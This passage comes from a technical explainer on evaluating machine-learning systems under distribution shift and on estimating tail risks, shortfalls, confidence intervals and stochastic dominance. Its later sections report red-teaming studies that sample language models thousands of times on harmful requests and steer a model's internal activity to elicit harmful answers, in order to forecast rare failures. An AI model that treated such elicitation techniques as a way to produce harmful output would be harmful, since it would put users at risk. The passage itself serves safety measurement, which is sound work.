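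Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a chosen size, S, on which this correlation is as low as possible. It starts from a table of which models classified which new images correctly. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so each image gets a weight between 0 and 1, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to minimise:

correlation + λ × (S − sum of weights)²

The second term keeps the total weight near S, and λ sets how strictly. The search favours images that the generally stronger models tend to get wrong and the weaker ones tend to get right. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among its results, and the remaining 20% to calculate the published correlations.

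| Data | Correlation on all new data | Selected examples | Correlation on the selection | Rank correlation on the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour images, one new hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.89 | 1,000 of 6,122 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
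| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

These values come from the paper's full results. Its main text gives −0.60 for the same 55,000 X-rays, but the discrepancy matters little because the correlation on a slightly smaller selection of 50,000 is −0.83. On PACS, only a small subset has a correlation as strong as −0.30.

The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using it doesn't change their conclusions. This is true for the X-rays and the comments, but the rank correlation is positive for PACS and the tumour images in the table. In those two cases, models that did better in familiar conditions still tended to rank higher under the shift.

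They also compared the selections with two simpler ones. Random subsets of the X-rays kept a correlation of about 0.84, as expected. The second control used the images that the most models got wrong, to check that OODSelect wasn't just collecting difficult or mislabelled images. The paper describes the correlation on these images as near zero, but this is true only for some set sizes. The correlation is exactly zero for the smallest sets, presumably because every model gets every image wrong, and 0.84 for the 55,000 most misclassified X-rays. The latter result supports the paper's argument, because selecting by difficulty alone leaves the correlation positive at the size where OODSelect reverses it.

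### Can a searched-for subset prove anything?

One objection is that a search through tens of thousands of images might be expected to find some subset with a negative correlation by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that such a subset need not exist, and that the limited result on PACS shows that the search can come close to failing. The pattern also persisted in models the search never used, where it should have disappeared if the search had merely exploited accidental errors. It persisted, though with a different strength, when the models used for the search and those used for the test came from different architecture families.

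This is good evidence against luck, but it doesn't establish the cause, because models trained on the same data can share errors for many reasons. The test also held back models but not images, so it doesn't show how to recognise a new patient who belongs to the subset. Patients' records gave some clues. A category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was present in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, a real but modest difference. For the ordinary photographs, AI-written descriptions gave inconsistent explanations. Salaudeen and colleagues are suitably cautious in the published abstract, writing that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of pooling different examples, where the preprint has "is often".

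A negative correlation describes how models rank, not how far they fall below a baseline. Suppose three models have accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90% on familiar data, and 78%, 77% and 76% on a selected subset. Their ranking reverses, but none of them falls below a baseline of 70%. If they instead scored 40%, 50% and 60% on the subset, their ranking would stay the same, but all three would fall below the baseline.

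A correlation of −0.46 across hundreds of models is a loose tendency, so the best model might well end up in the middle rather than become the worst. In the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as warning that the best average model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. That is possible, but the negative correlation doesn't establish it. A hospital that has already chosen a model should calculate that model's shortfall on the selected images.

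The reversal didn't extend to vision-language models, which classify images from written descriptions without training on the task. Their correlations on the selected images ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been unfamiliar to those models, or both may have been in their training data.

### The hardest mix of existing cases

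OODSelect needs many models and a labelled test set from the new setting. A hospital with one model and only its own records can use the method in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020), which estimates how the model would perform if the existing kinds of patient appeared in the least favourable proportions. The testers specify what may change, what must stay the same, and how large a share of the patients to keep.

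Take a diagnostic model that is less accurate for patients who have had a certain blood test:

| Patients | Share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, tested | 10% | 70% |
| Younger, untested | 40% | 95% |
| Older, tested | 10% | 60% |
| Older, untested | 40% | 90% |

Overall accuracy is 87%. The hardest 40% of patients are both tested groups and half of the older untested group, and accuracy on them is (10 × 60 + 10 × 70 + 20 × 90) / 40 = 77.5%. But three quarters of these patients are older, so this subset mixes a change in testing with a change in age. To isolate the change in testing, the method takes the hardest 40% within each age group. Half of these patients have had the test, compared with 20% of all patients, and accuracy is 78.8%.

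This worst-fraction average is taken over kinds of patient instead of individual right-or-wrong diagnoses. The fraction limits how far the mix of patients can change. With a fraction of 40%, no kind of patient can become more than 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as common as before.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used 10,000 patients from a hospital that ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of its emergency patients, and kept demographics and disease status fixed. Among the hardest 39% of patients, the ordering rate was 23%, the same as at a second hospital with similar patients. The model's real accuracy at the second hospital was roughly equal to the worst-case estimate. Such an estimate only has to be at or below the real result, so the close match shows it wasn't too pessimistic here. One pair of hospitals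 in the same network can't show how often the match would be this close.

They also compared the model with qSOFA, a simple bedside score, on the same subsets. The model was significantly more accurate at every subset size, and they took this as evidence that it was safe relative to standard care. But these are the subsets where the model is least accurate, and it may do worse relative to qSOFA on others. If the model gets 90% in one group and qSOFA gets 95%, the search may miss that group because 90% isn't low enough. Testers looking for shortfalls should instead search for the subset where the model falls furthest below the baseline. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because only 2.1% of patients in the full dataset had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

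The method can change how common a situation is in the data, but it can't represent a situation that is absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of predicting performance in intensive care from emergency department records, since some events happen only in intensive care. Similarly, reweighting images from an old scanner can't produce images from a new one.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a shift may involve facts that the text doesn't contain, such as the writer's circumstances. An estimate of a language model's performance that adjusts only for what is in the text can then be too optimistic.

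### Language models and agents under shift

Most of the evidence for the line comes from image classifiers, but some recent work on language models fits it. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that models' prediction error on familiar data is a better guide to how well they will do on unfamiliar data than measures of their internal structure. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues that resistance to changes in wording largely comes with being good at the task.

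Accuracy is easy to mistake for robustness. *LANTERN* (2026), a test on noisy text, reports that models trained to follow instructions are more robust than their base models, based partly on their higher accuracy. Higher accuracy on noisy text is useful, but comparing robustness also requires each model's score on clean text. Among the base models, those in the Llama family varied most, with an average drop of about 4%.

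Small changes can alter which model looks best. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for making 68 kinds of change to text, cites two further results from Romanou and colleagues' work on altered benchmark questions. Accuracy fell by up to 12%, and a single kind of change reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases. How much the reversals matter depends on how close the models were to begin with. The tool also measures how well each change preserves the meaning. Without this check, a change that alters the correct answer would look like a failure of the model. The check also exposed two defects in the tool's code.

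Shifted test sets also vary in what they detect. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that shifted question-answering datasets differ greatly in how well they indicate whether a model relies on known shortcuts, which are superficial cues that models use in place of understanding the question. Two datasets may also seem to agree only because generally better models do well on both. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the effect of performance on familiar data before calculating the correlation between two datasets. Testers could use the same check to see whether a second shifted test adds anything to the first.

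For agents, conditions can change during the task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robot benchmark, separates shifts that testers set up before an attempt from changes they make while the robot is working. A robot that copes with an unusual starting position may still fail when the object it is reaching for moves, so one average over both kinds of test would hide which ability the robot lacks.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an agent's own actions also change its conditions. The software tools it calls may change, and its stored notes may go out of date. Two agents that start in the same condition can therefore face different ones a few steps later. This makes the drop in success rate per step a poor guide to the drop per task. If a task needs twenty correct steps and the agent's success rate per step falls from 99% to 97%, its success rate on the whole task falls from 82% to 54%,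 assuming that steps fail independently. That assumption fails if one mistake puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation where further mistakes are more likely, and testers then have to measure the drop on whole tasks.

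## Sampling error in downside figures

Every score so far comes from a finite set of tasks and runs, so a second test of the same system would give somewhat different scores. Downside figures vary more than averages between tests because they often depend on only a few of the results. The average of the worst 5% of 1,000 results uses only 50 of them. If results follow a normal distribution, its standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) is about 2.5 times that of the overall average, so testers need about six times as many results for the same precision. Many downside figures are also biased, meaning that their average over many repeated tests would still be too high or too low.

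### Shortfalls made of noise

Suppose a system exactly matches the baseline in a cell, and testers measure its score there with a standard error of 4 points, about what a 100-question test gives when the system gets 80% right. The measured score is as likely to be too high as too low, so the errors cancel in an average, but the mean shortfall counts the low scores and sets the high ones to zero. For normally distributed differences with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, the mean shortfall is 4 × 0.399 = 1.6 points, although the true shortfall is zero.

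The bias is largest at the baseline and shrinks with distance from it in either direction. It is 0.33 for a cell 4 points above or below the baseline and 0.03 for one 8 points away. If the differences given for the four invented systems are their true ones, and testers measure every cell with a standard error of 4, these are the figures they should expect:

| System | True mean shortfall | Measured | True shortfall frequency | Measured |
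|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| B | 0 | 1.3 | 0% | 40% |
| C | 2.4 | 2.4 | 20% | 22% |
| D | 2.4 | 2.6 | 60% | 50% |

B never truly falls below the baseline, but it appears to do so almost twice as often as C because eight of its cells are exactly at the baseline, where noise can push them below it. D appears to fall short less often than it really does because noise lifts some of its small failures above the baseline.

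Adding tasks doesn't remove this bias. A thousand cells whose true scores equal the baseline would still give a mean shortfall of 1.6, only more precisely. Using four times as many runs or questions per cell halves the standard error and reduces the false shortfall from 1.6 to 0.8. A system run once per cell will therefore look worse than an identical one run four times. If the baseline is also a measured score, with an independent standard error of 4, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 and the false shortfall rises from 1.6 to 2.3.

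Testers can check for noise by splitting the runs in each cell into two halves. They use the first half to pick out the cells where the system seems to be below the baseline. They then add up the second-half shortfalls in those cells, counting surpluses as negative, and divide by the total number of cells. For B the result is zero on average. In general this figure is too low on average and the ordinary mean shortfall is too high, so a large gap between them is a sign that noise matters.

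None of this applies when users experience the variation between runs. A user who gets a single attempt bears the shortfall of that attempt, and averaging the shortfalls of individual runs gives an unbiased estimate of the shortfall such a user should expect. The optimality gap is one such average.

### The worst of many groups

Sampling error also tends to make the worst group look worse than it is. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time in each of 20 groups, and testers use 100 items per group. Each group's score has a standard error of 4 points. The lowest of 20 normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard deviations below their mean, so the expected worst-group accuracy is about 80 − 1.87 × 4 = 72.5%. The results would show an average gap of about 7.5 points between the overall accuracy and the worst group's, even though the system is equally accurate in every group.

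This gets worse with more groups and with smaller ones. With 100 groups of the same size, the lowest score would be about 70%, and with 20 groups of 25 items, it would be about 65%. When groups differ in size, the smallest tend to have both the lowest and the highest scores because their scores vary most.

Testers can calculate how low the worst score is likely to be if all the groups are equal. With 20 groups of 100 items and a true score of 80% in every group, at least one group scores 67% or lower in only about 3% of tests. A worst score of 67% is therefore reasonable evidence of a real weakness, but 72% isn't. Testers can also retest the apparent worst group on new items. If the groups are really equal, its new score will be 80% on average.

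### Failures that a small test misses

Noise in group averages makes the worst group look too bad, whereas a small sample of individual results can make a system look too good because it may contain none of the rare failures. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all 100 attempts in a test. If each failure falls 50 points below the baseline, the true mean shortfall is 0.5 points, but more than a third of such tests would show zero. The mean shortfall is still correct when averaged over many tests, because those that catch failures offset those that don't, but a tester usually runs only one.

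After n attempts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Zero failures in 100 attempts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

Estimates of CVaR, the average of the worst results, are too optimistic on average when samples are small. In the earlier pass-or-fail example with a 3% failure rate, the true average of the worst 5% is 0.4. In a sample of 20 attempts, the worst 5% is a single attempt, which is a pass in 54% of samples, so the average estimate is 0.54.

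Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how many failures can be missed by testing only one answer per request. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests and counted the requests for which a model gave at least one harmful answer. With one answer per request, generated by always taking the most likely next word, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

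Another language model judged the answers, and even a very accurate judge can distort the counts at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then after 10,000 samples each, 63% of requests that never produce harm would still have at least one answer flagged as harmful. These counts are less certain than they look, though judging errors alone are unlikely to explain such large differences between models.

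### The stratified bootstrap

The usual way to show how much a figure could vary is a confidence interval. Few downside figures have a simple formula for one, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend the stratified bootstrap, which works for almost any summary of a table with several runs per task:

1. For each task separately, draw as many runs as it has, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
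2. Calculate the summary from the new table.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times.
4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

Suppose a system's three runs differ from the baseline by −6, 0 and +3 on one task and by +2, +5 and −3 on another. The mean shortfall over the six runs is (6 + 3) / 6 = 1.5. One resample might contain −6, −6 and +3 for the first task and +2, +2 and +5 for the second, which gives a mean shortfall of 12 / 6 = 2. Over all possible resamples, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 3.5.

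Stratified resampling draws runs within each task, so every task appears in every resample. The interval therefore shows how much the results could vary with new runs on the same tasks. It doesn't include uncertainty about how the system would do on other tasks.

Intervals computed by resampling are too narrow when there are very few runs. Resampling three runs gives only two thirds of the variance that would be estimated for new runs from the same data, so the interval for an average is about 18% too short. Agarwal and colleagues checked this by training one Atari algorithm 200 times and treating the result across all 200 runs as the true value. Intervals from ten runs contained the true value about as often as they should, while those from three runs were too narrow.

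If the table contains no failures, no bootstrap resample does either, so the interval for the mean shortfall runs from 0 to 0. The bootstrap also doesn't correct the bias from noise. When testers measure shortfalls from cell averages, resampling adds more noise, so the resampled shortfalls are on average even larger than the already inflated original.

### A hundred runs on Atari

Agarwal and colleagues tested how far published comparisons on the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark depended on luck. Most published results came from three or five runs, and a few came from ten or twenty. Agarwal's team trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of those runs to see what a researcher with fewer runs would have reported.

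The usual summary was the median over games of each game's average score. Some published medians were far above or below the value expected from the 100 runs, and DER was probably better than OTR, although the published medians ranked OTR higher. The median was also biased. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a version of DrQ.

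In another test, they compared SPR with a copy of itself with artificially raised scores. Using the median, they needed 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. Even when the two were identical, medians from 100 runs could differ by 20%. They needed far fewer runs with the interquartile mean, but it leaves out the worst results.

CURL's apparent advantage came partly from its scoring, which was similar to reporting the best evaluation during training instead of the final one. The highest of several noisy scores is biased upward, just as the worst-group score is biased downward. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its score was far higher than CURL's.

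The study mainly covers medians and interquartile means, so its run counts don't apply directly to shortfalls or CVaR. But it shows that rankings of algorithms based on 3 to 10 runs can be wrong even when the summary statistic ignores extreme results. An average of the worst few runs would be even harder to estimate.

### Spending the test budget where failures start

When testers can do only a limited number of runs, they can get more precision from them by choosing which situations to test. Tail-Influence Sampling (TIS), which Bourigault and colleagues proposed in September 2026, does this for tasks with many steps. To use it, testers must be able to start from any situation and sample what happens next, as in a simulator. The alternative is a complete rollout, which runs the whole task from the beginning and may seldom reach the situations that cause the worst outcomes.

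TIS begins with a small pilot that samples every combination of situation and action equally often. From these samples it builds a provisional model of the task and calculates how much each sampled outcome would move the estimate of CVaR. It then takes most of the remaining samples from combinations whose outcomes move the estimate by widely varying amounts, and spreads a small share equally across all combinations. The final estimate uses only the samples taken after the pilot.

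The budget rule comes from survey statistics. Suppose two combinations have effects on CVaR with standard deviations of 1 and 3. If N samples are split equally between them, the variance of the estimate is 1/(N/2) + 9/(N/2) = 20/N. Splitting the samples in proportion to the standard deviations, with a quarter for the first combination and three quarters for the second, reduces the variance to 16/N.

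On a slippery version of CliffWalking, in which a simulated walker tries to cross a grid beside a cliff, TIS estimated the average of the worst 10% of results. Its mean squared error was 41% lower than with samples allocated by estimated visit frequency and 76% lower than with complete rollouts of the same total length. It was only 18% lower than with a similar method aimed at the mean. Much of the gain therefore came from allocating samples by influence rather than from targeting the worst results. The rollouts were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't start from chosen situations.

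The pilot uses samples, so it is worth running only if it improves the later sampling enough to make up for them. When Bourigault and colleagues constructed a problem in which every combination mattered equally, TIS had at least four times the squared error of equal sampling. When only one of ten combinations mattered, its squared error was about a fifth that of equal sampling.

Results were mixed when a language model answered a question and then reviewed its own answer several times. In the six-call workflows on MMLU-Pro, plain TIS had 1.4 times the error of equal sampling for one model and 1.8 times for another, because the pilot had missed rare but important outcomes and TIS then gave too few samples to the situations where they occur. A modified version, which averages the TIS allocation with one based on visit frequency, reduced the error to 6–9% of the error under equal sampling and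 did best for five of the six models.

On questions about financial reports, the modified version beat visit frequency and rollouts for one model at larger budgets but lost to both for another, whose answers hardly varied. Optimizing for the mean worked as well or better there, since bad answers were so rare that CVaR and the mean moved together. These tests used stored model answers, so they don't show what resources the method would need with live models.

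### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Even a well-planned test is tiny compared with the number of requests a popular model receives. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to estimate the risk from requests beyond the size of the test. For every test request, they measured the probability p that the model produces a particular unwanted output, which can be tiny but still above zero. They converted each probability to a score:

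score = −log(−log p)

If the highest scores follow a pattern common in extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums), they lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the request at the cutoff for the riskiest 1% has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest request has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when rarity increases tenfold. On the fitted line, it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 for one request in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The predicted probability for the riskiest of 100,000 requests is therefore 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%.

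They tested this method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, which, given the average error, implies that the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With 1,000 test requests, the average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the simpler one in 72%, which matters because an underestimate can make a model look safe.

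When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test requests to forecast the chance of at least one unwanted output among up to 500,000 requests, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. They write that they never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and predicting behaviour over billions of requests would mean going much further. The line behind each forecast is also fitted to only ten points, so an unusual test set can change the forecast a great deal.

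To keep costs down, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, so an equally harmful answer in other words didn't count. Angell and colleagues offer a cheaper way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, using importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change:

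estimated probability = average of (harm × probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

Harm is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, the estimate is 0.5 / 5,000 = 0.0001. The method can estimate probabilities this small from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

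The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request while using only a tenth to a twentieth as many. But 10,000 ordinary samples are a weak standard for very rare outputs, since an output with a probability of 0.0001 appears only once among them on average. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to predict the risk from new requests:

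chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds a risk threshold = 1 − (share of tested requests at or below it)^n

If 1% of tested requests exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new requests does is 1 − 0.99^100 = 63%. In one test, 309 harmful requests were each reworded 25 times, and a random 30% of the results predicted the other 70% well. The test was easy because rewordings of the same request were almost certainly in both parts, and because it involved little extrapolation. The formula also gives a risk of zero for any threshold above the highest value in the test.

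### Upper bounds that don't assume a distribution

Testers can calculate a limit that a tail figure is unlikely to exceed, instead of estimating the figure itself. Methods for this usually work with losses, where higher is worse. They require calibration data, meaning cases with known losses that resemble the cases in use, but the losses don't have to follow a normal or any other particular distribution.

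The simplest upper bound on the 95% quantile of losses is the largest observed loss. If more than 5% of all cases had losses above some value, the chance that 59 random cases would all fall at or below it would be less than 0.95^59, or 4.8%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of future losses will exceed the largest loss in a random sample of 59.

A bound on CVaR is harder because it depends on how large the unseen losses are. Suppose no loss can exceed 1 and the largest of the 59 is 0.5. The worst 5% of future cases could all have a loss of 1, so the bound on their average is 1, no better than the assumed maximum. With 299 cases, at most 1% of future losses exceed the largest observed one. If that loss is again 0.5, the average of the worst 5% is at most (1 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.6.

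*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) gets tighter bounds by using all the sorted losses. For each loss, the method calculates a lower limit on the share of future losses at or below it, with 95% confidence that all the limits hold together. These limits define a worst plausible distribution, which gives a bound on any quantile or CVaR. In a test on recognising objects in photographs, the best bound on CVaR was 0.419, about twice the actual value of 0.207. The best bound on the mean was 0.055, compared with an actual mean of 0.048. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses the same family of measures to choose prompts for language models.

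When developers use an upper bound on CVaR to set a safety threshold, a loose bound makes the system reject acceptable answers and generate more. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, generate several answers to each prompt and accept only those that an automatic scorer rates below a toxicity threshold. They choose the most permissive threshold at which the upper bound on CVaR stays within a set limit. They use a tighter bound, the estimated CVaR plus 1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence. In their tests, it kept toxicity within the limit and required fewer generated answers than the older bounds, though they used another automatic scorer in place of human raters.

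The paper's introduction describes guarantees for finite samples, but the theorem holds only in the limit as the sample size approaches infinity. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, tested that paper's method with 200 calibration cases on three tasks. It kept CVaR within the limit in only about 84% of 1,000 repetitions, which they count as a failure. The older bounds kept CVaR within the limit every time but were more conservative than necessary. For object recognition, the best of them made the system list 6.8 possible objects per photograph, compared with 3.3 for Shi and colleagues' own method, which stayed within the limit in 96% of repetitions.

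Shi and colleagues sort the calibration losses, which divide the loss scale into intervals. If future losses come from the same distribution, every way of spreading them over these intervals is equally likely. They therefore sample many such spreads, give each future loss the highest value in its interval, and calculate CVaR each time. The bound is a high percentile of these CVaR values.

### When the calibration data no longer fit

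All these guarantees require that the calibration cases and the future cases come from the same distribution. A hospital could calibrate on 299 images from its old scanner and get a bound of 0.6, then find an average loss of 0.9 on images from a new one. The calculation would be correct, but its probabilities apply only to random draws from the old scanner's images. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may not hold when the data change, and *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), which controls CVaR while training a model, lists a similar limitation. Extrapolation has the same weakness, since Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of requests, not the kind of request.

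One repair is to weight each calibration case by how many times more common its kind is in the new conditions. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a guarantee of this type for average losses, assuming that the weights are known, but testers usually have to estimate them. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require larger calibration samples, and that capping them generally introduces bias. If a kind of case makes up 1% of 1,000 calibration cases and half of the new ones, ten cases carry half the total weight. The sample then estimates an average only about as precisely as 40 equally weighted cases would. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of case that is missing from the calibration data.

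Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, update it after every observed loss, tightening it when recent losses are too high and relaxing it when they are low. They guarantee that CVaR over the whole sequence of T results will exceed the limit by at most a constant divided by √T. This holds however the data change, even if an opponent chooses them.

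That constant can be large. For losses between 0 and 1 and a tail level of 5%, the main term in their proof is about 109/√T, so the guarantee rules nothing out until there are about 12,000 results, although the method may work well much sooner. The guarantee also covers only the sequence as a whole, so the system can still do badly for a period after a sudden change. And the system has to learn each loss soon after acting, which isn't possible in a hospital that confirms its diagnoses months later.

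## Comparing systems and writing the report

Testers who rank several systems have to choose a baseline, a tail level and a penalty for deep failures, and each choice can change the ranking. But occasionally one system is at least as good as another across a range of choices, which economists call stochastic dominance.

### Stochastic dominance

System X dominates system Y at first order if, for every possible score, X is at least as likely as Y to beat it. When both systems have the same number of results, testers can check this by sorting each system's results from worst to best. X dominates if each of its results is at least as good as Y's result at the same rank. X's shortfall frequency is then no higher than Y's at any baseline.

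None of the four invented systems dominates another in this way. They all average +4, and a system that did at least as well at every rank and better at one would have a higher average.

X has second-order dominance over Y if, for every k, the sum of X's k worst results is at least as large as the sum of Y's k worst.

| System | Worst 1 | Worst 2 | Worst 3 | Worst 4 | Worst 6 | Worst 8 | All 10 |
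|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| C | −12 | −24 | −16 | −8 | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| D | −4 | −8 | −12 | −16 | −24 | 8 | 40 |

A is never behind, so it dominates the other three at second order. Dividing each total by the number of results in it gives the worst-fraction average (CVaR), so A also has the best CVaR at every tail level. Second-order dominance also means that A's mean shortfall is no larger than the others' at any baseline. It doesn't guarantee a lower shortfall frequency, since A falls short more often than C when the baseline is 5 points higher.

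C and D cross between the third and fourth results, so neither dominates. Their mean shortfalls are equal at the original baseline, but D's is smaller if the baseline is slightly lower and C's is smaller if it is slightly higher. B doesn't dominate C either, because B has the larger mean shortfall once the baseline rises by more than 4 points.

System A has second-order dominance over B, C and D, so anyone who prefers higher scores and gains no more from each extra point than from the one before should never prefer B, C or D to A. Choosing among the other three requires a judgement about harm.

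### Ranking language models by dominance

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) applied these ideas to language models and also examined mean-risk scores, which subtract a measure of risk from the mean. A sensible mean-risk score should never rank a system below one that it dominates. The mean minus the standard deviation fails this test. If A gained 20 points in one cell, its mean would rise from 4 to 6 and its standard deviation from 0 to 6, so its score would drop from 4 to 0. Subtracting the average distance below the mean instead gives 6 − 1.8 = 4.2, so the score correctly rises.

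Passing the test is a minimum requirement. The mean minus the average distance below the mean passes, but it gives B and C the same score of 0.8, even though only C ever misses the baseline. CVaR also passes, and at a tail level of 20% it puts B 12 points ahead of C.

Real systems' curves usually cross, so Nitsure and colleagues measured how close each model came to dominating each of the others. They plotted the running totals as curves and calculated a violation ratio, which is the share of the squared distance between two curves that comes from places where the model presumed better is behind. The ratio is 0 if that model fully dominates and 1 if the other does. They ranked models by their average ratio against all the others.

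In one test, twelve models followed 5,000 written instructions, and their answers were compared with the expected ones using eight automatic measures combined into one score. Flan-T5 ranked near last by dominance but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard figure that measures how often a model beats its rivals but not how badly it loses. In another test, on toxic text from five models, first- and second-order rankings mostly agreed, so looking at the tail made little difference.

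The violation ratio is less cautious than the paper's title suggests. For C over D it is only 0.11, because C is behind D in the worst third of results and ahead in the rest. At two of the three thresholds Nitsure and colleagues tried (0.25 and 0.4), C would count as almost dominating D, although C's failures are three times as deep. CVaR at a low tail level is a better measure for a buyer who is worried about deep failures.

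*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several measures at once, accounting for how they vary together. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) keeps every option that no other option dominates, instead of ranking them all in a single order. It compares human writing with five ways of choosing a language model's next word, using one automatic measure and two human ratings, and finds that the human writing is at least competitive.

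The set of survivors can be large. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) applied ordinary first-order dominance to a group of classifiers and could order only two pairs. If A weren't available, B, C and D would all survive, even at second order. That result is valid, but the buyer would still have to choose one of the three.

### What a reader needs

A reader who has to make that choice needs the following:

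1. The baseline for every cell, its source and its uncertainty, with the mean shortfall at a higher and a lower baseline.
2. The unit of averaging, which covers the number of runs in a cell, whether the testers averaged them before measuring the shortfall, and how much each cell counts.
3. The shortfall frequency and the average depth of a shortfall.
4. The average of the worst results, at a tail level that the testers fixed before they saw any results.
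5. Separate figures for each condition.
6. Intervals, with a statement of whether they allow for new runs, new tasks or both.
7. The table of cells, with the individual runs, the test software and the grader.

Papers often omit intervals. Garces Arias and colleagues found that the share of text-generation papers with no statistical validation rose from 57.3% in 2022 to 61.5% in 2024. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) argues that intervals for models' ranks have advantages over intervals for their scores. Since A, B, C and D have equal averages, the rank interval for each would run from 1 to 4, so readers would know not to take their order on a leaderboard seriously.

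A different grader may produce a different ranking. Abhishek and colleagues re-ranked their eleven models by CVaR after leaving out each of their three judges in turn. Leaving out OpenAI's judge didn't change the ranking, and leaving out either of the others reversed about three of the 55 pairs of models. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on any one judge, but the test can't reveal an error that all three share.

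### A report on the four systems

Suppose the testers can justify their requirement for each task to within 4 points. They average several runs in each cell, give every cell equal weight and fix the tail level at 20% in advance. The 95% interval for each difference is plus or minus 2 points, which accounts for variation between runs on the same tasks. Where a row gives two figures for the conditions, the figure for the familiar condition comes first.

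| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, familiar / shifted | 4 / 4 | 8 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| Shortfall frequency, familiar / shifted | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 40% | 40% / 80% |
| Average depth of a shortfall | none | none | 12 | 4 |
| Mean shortfall, familiar / shifted | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4.8 | 1.6 / 3.2 |
| Average of the worst 20% of cells | 4 | 0 | −12 | −4 |
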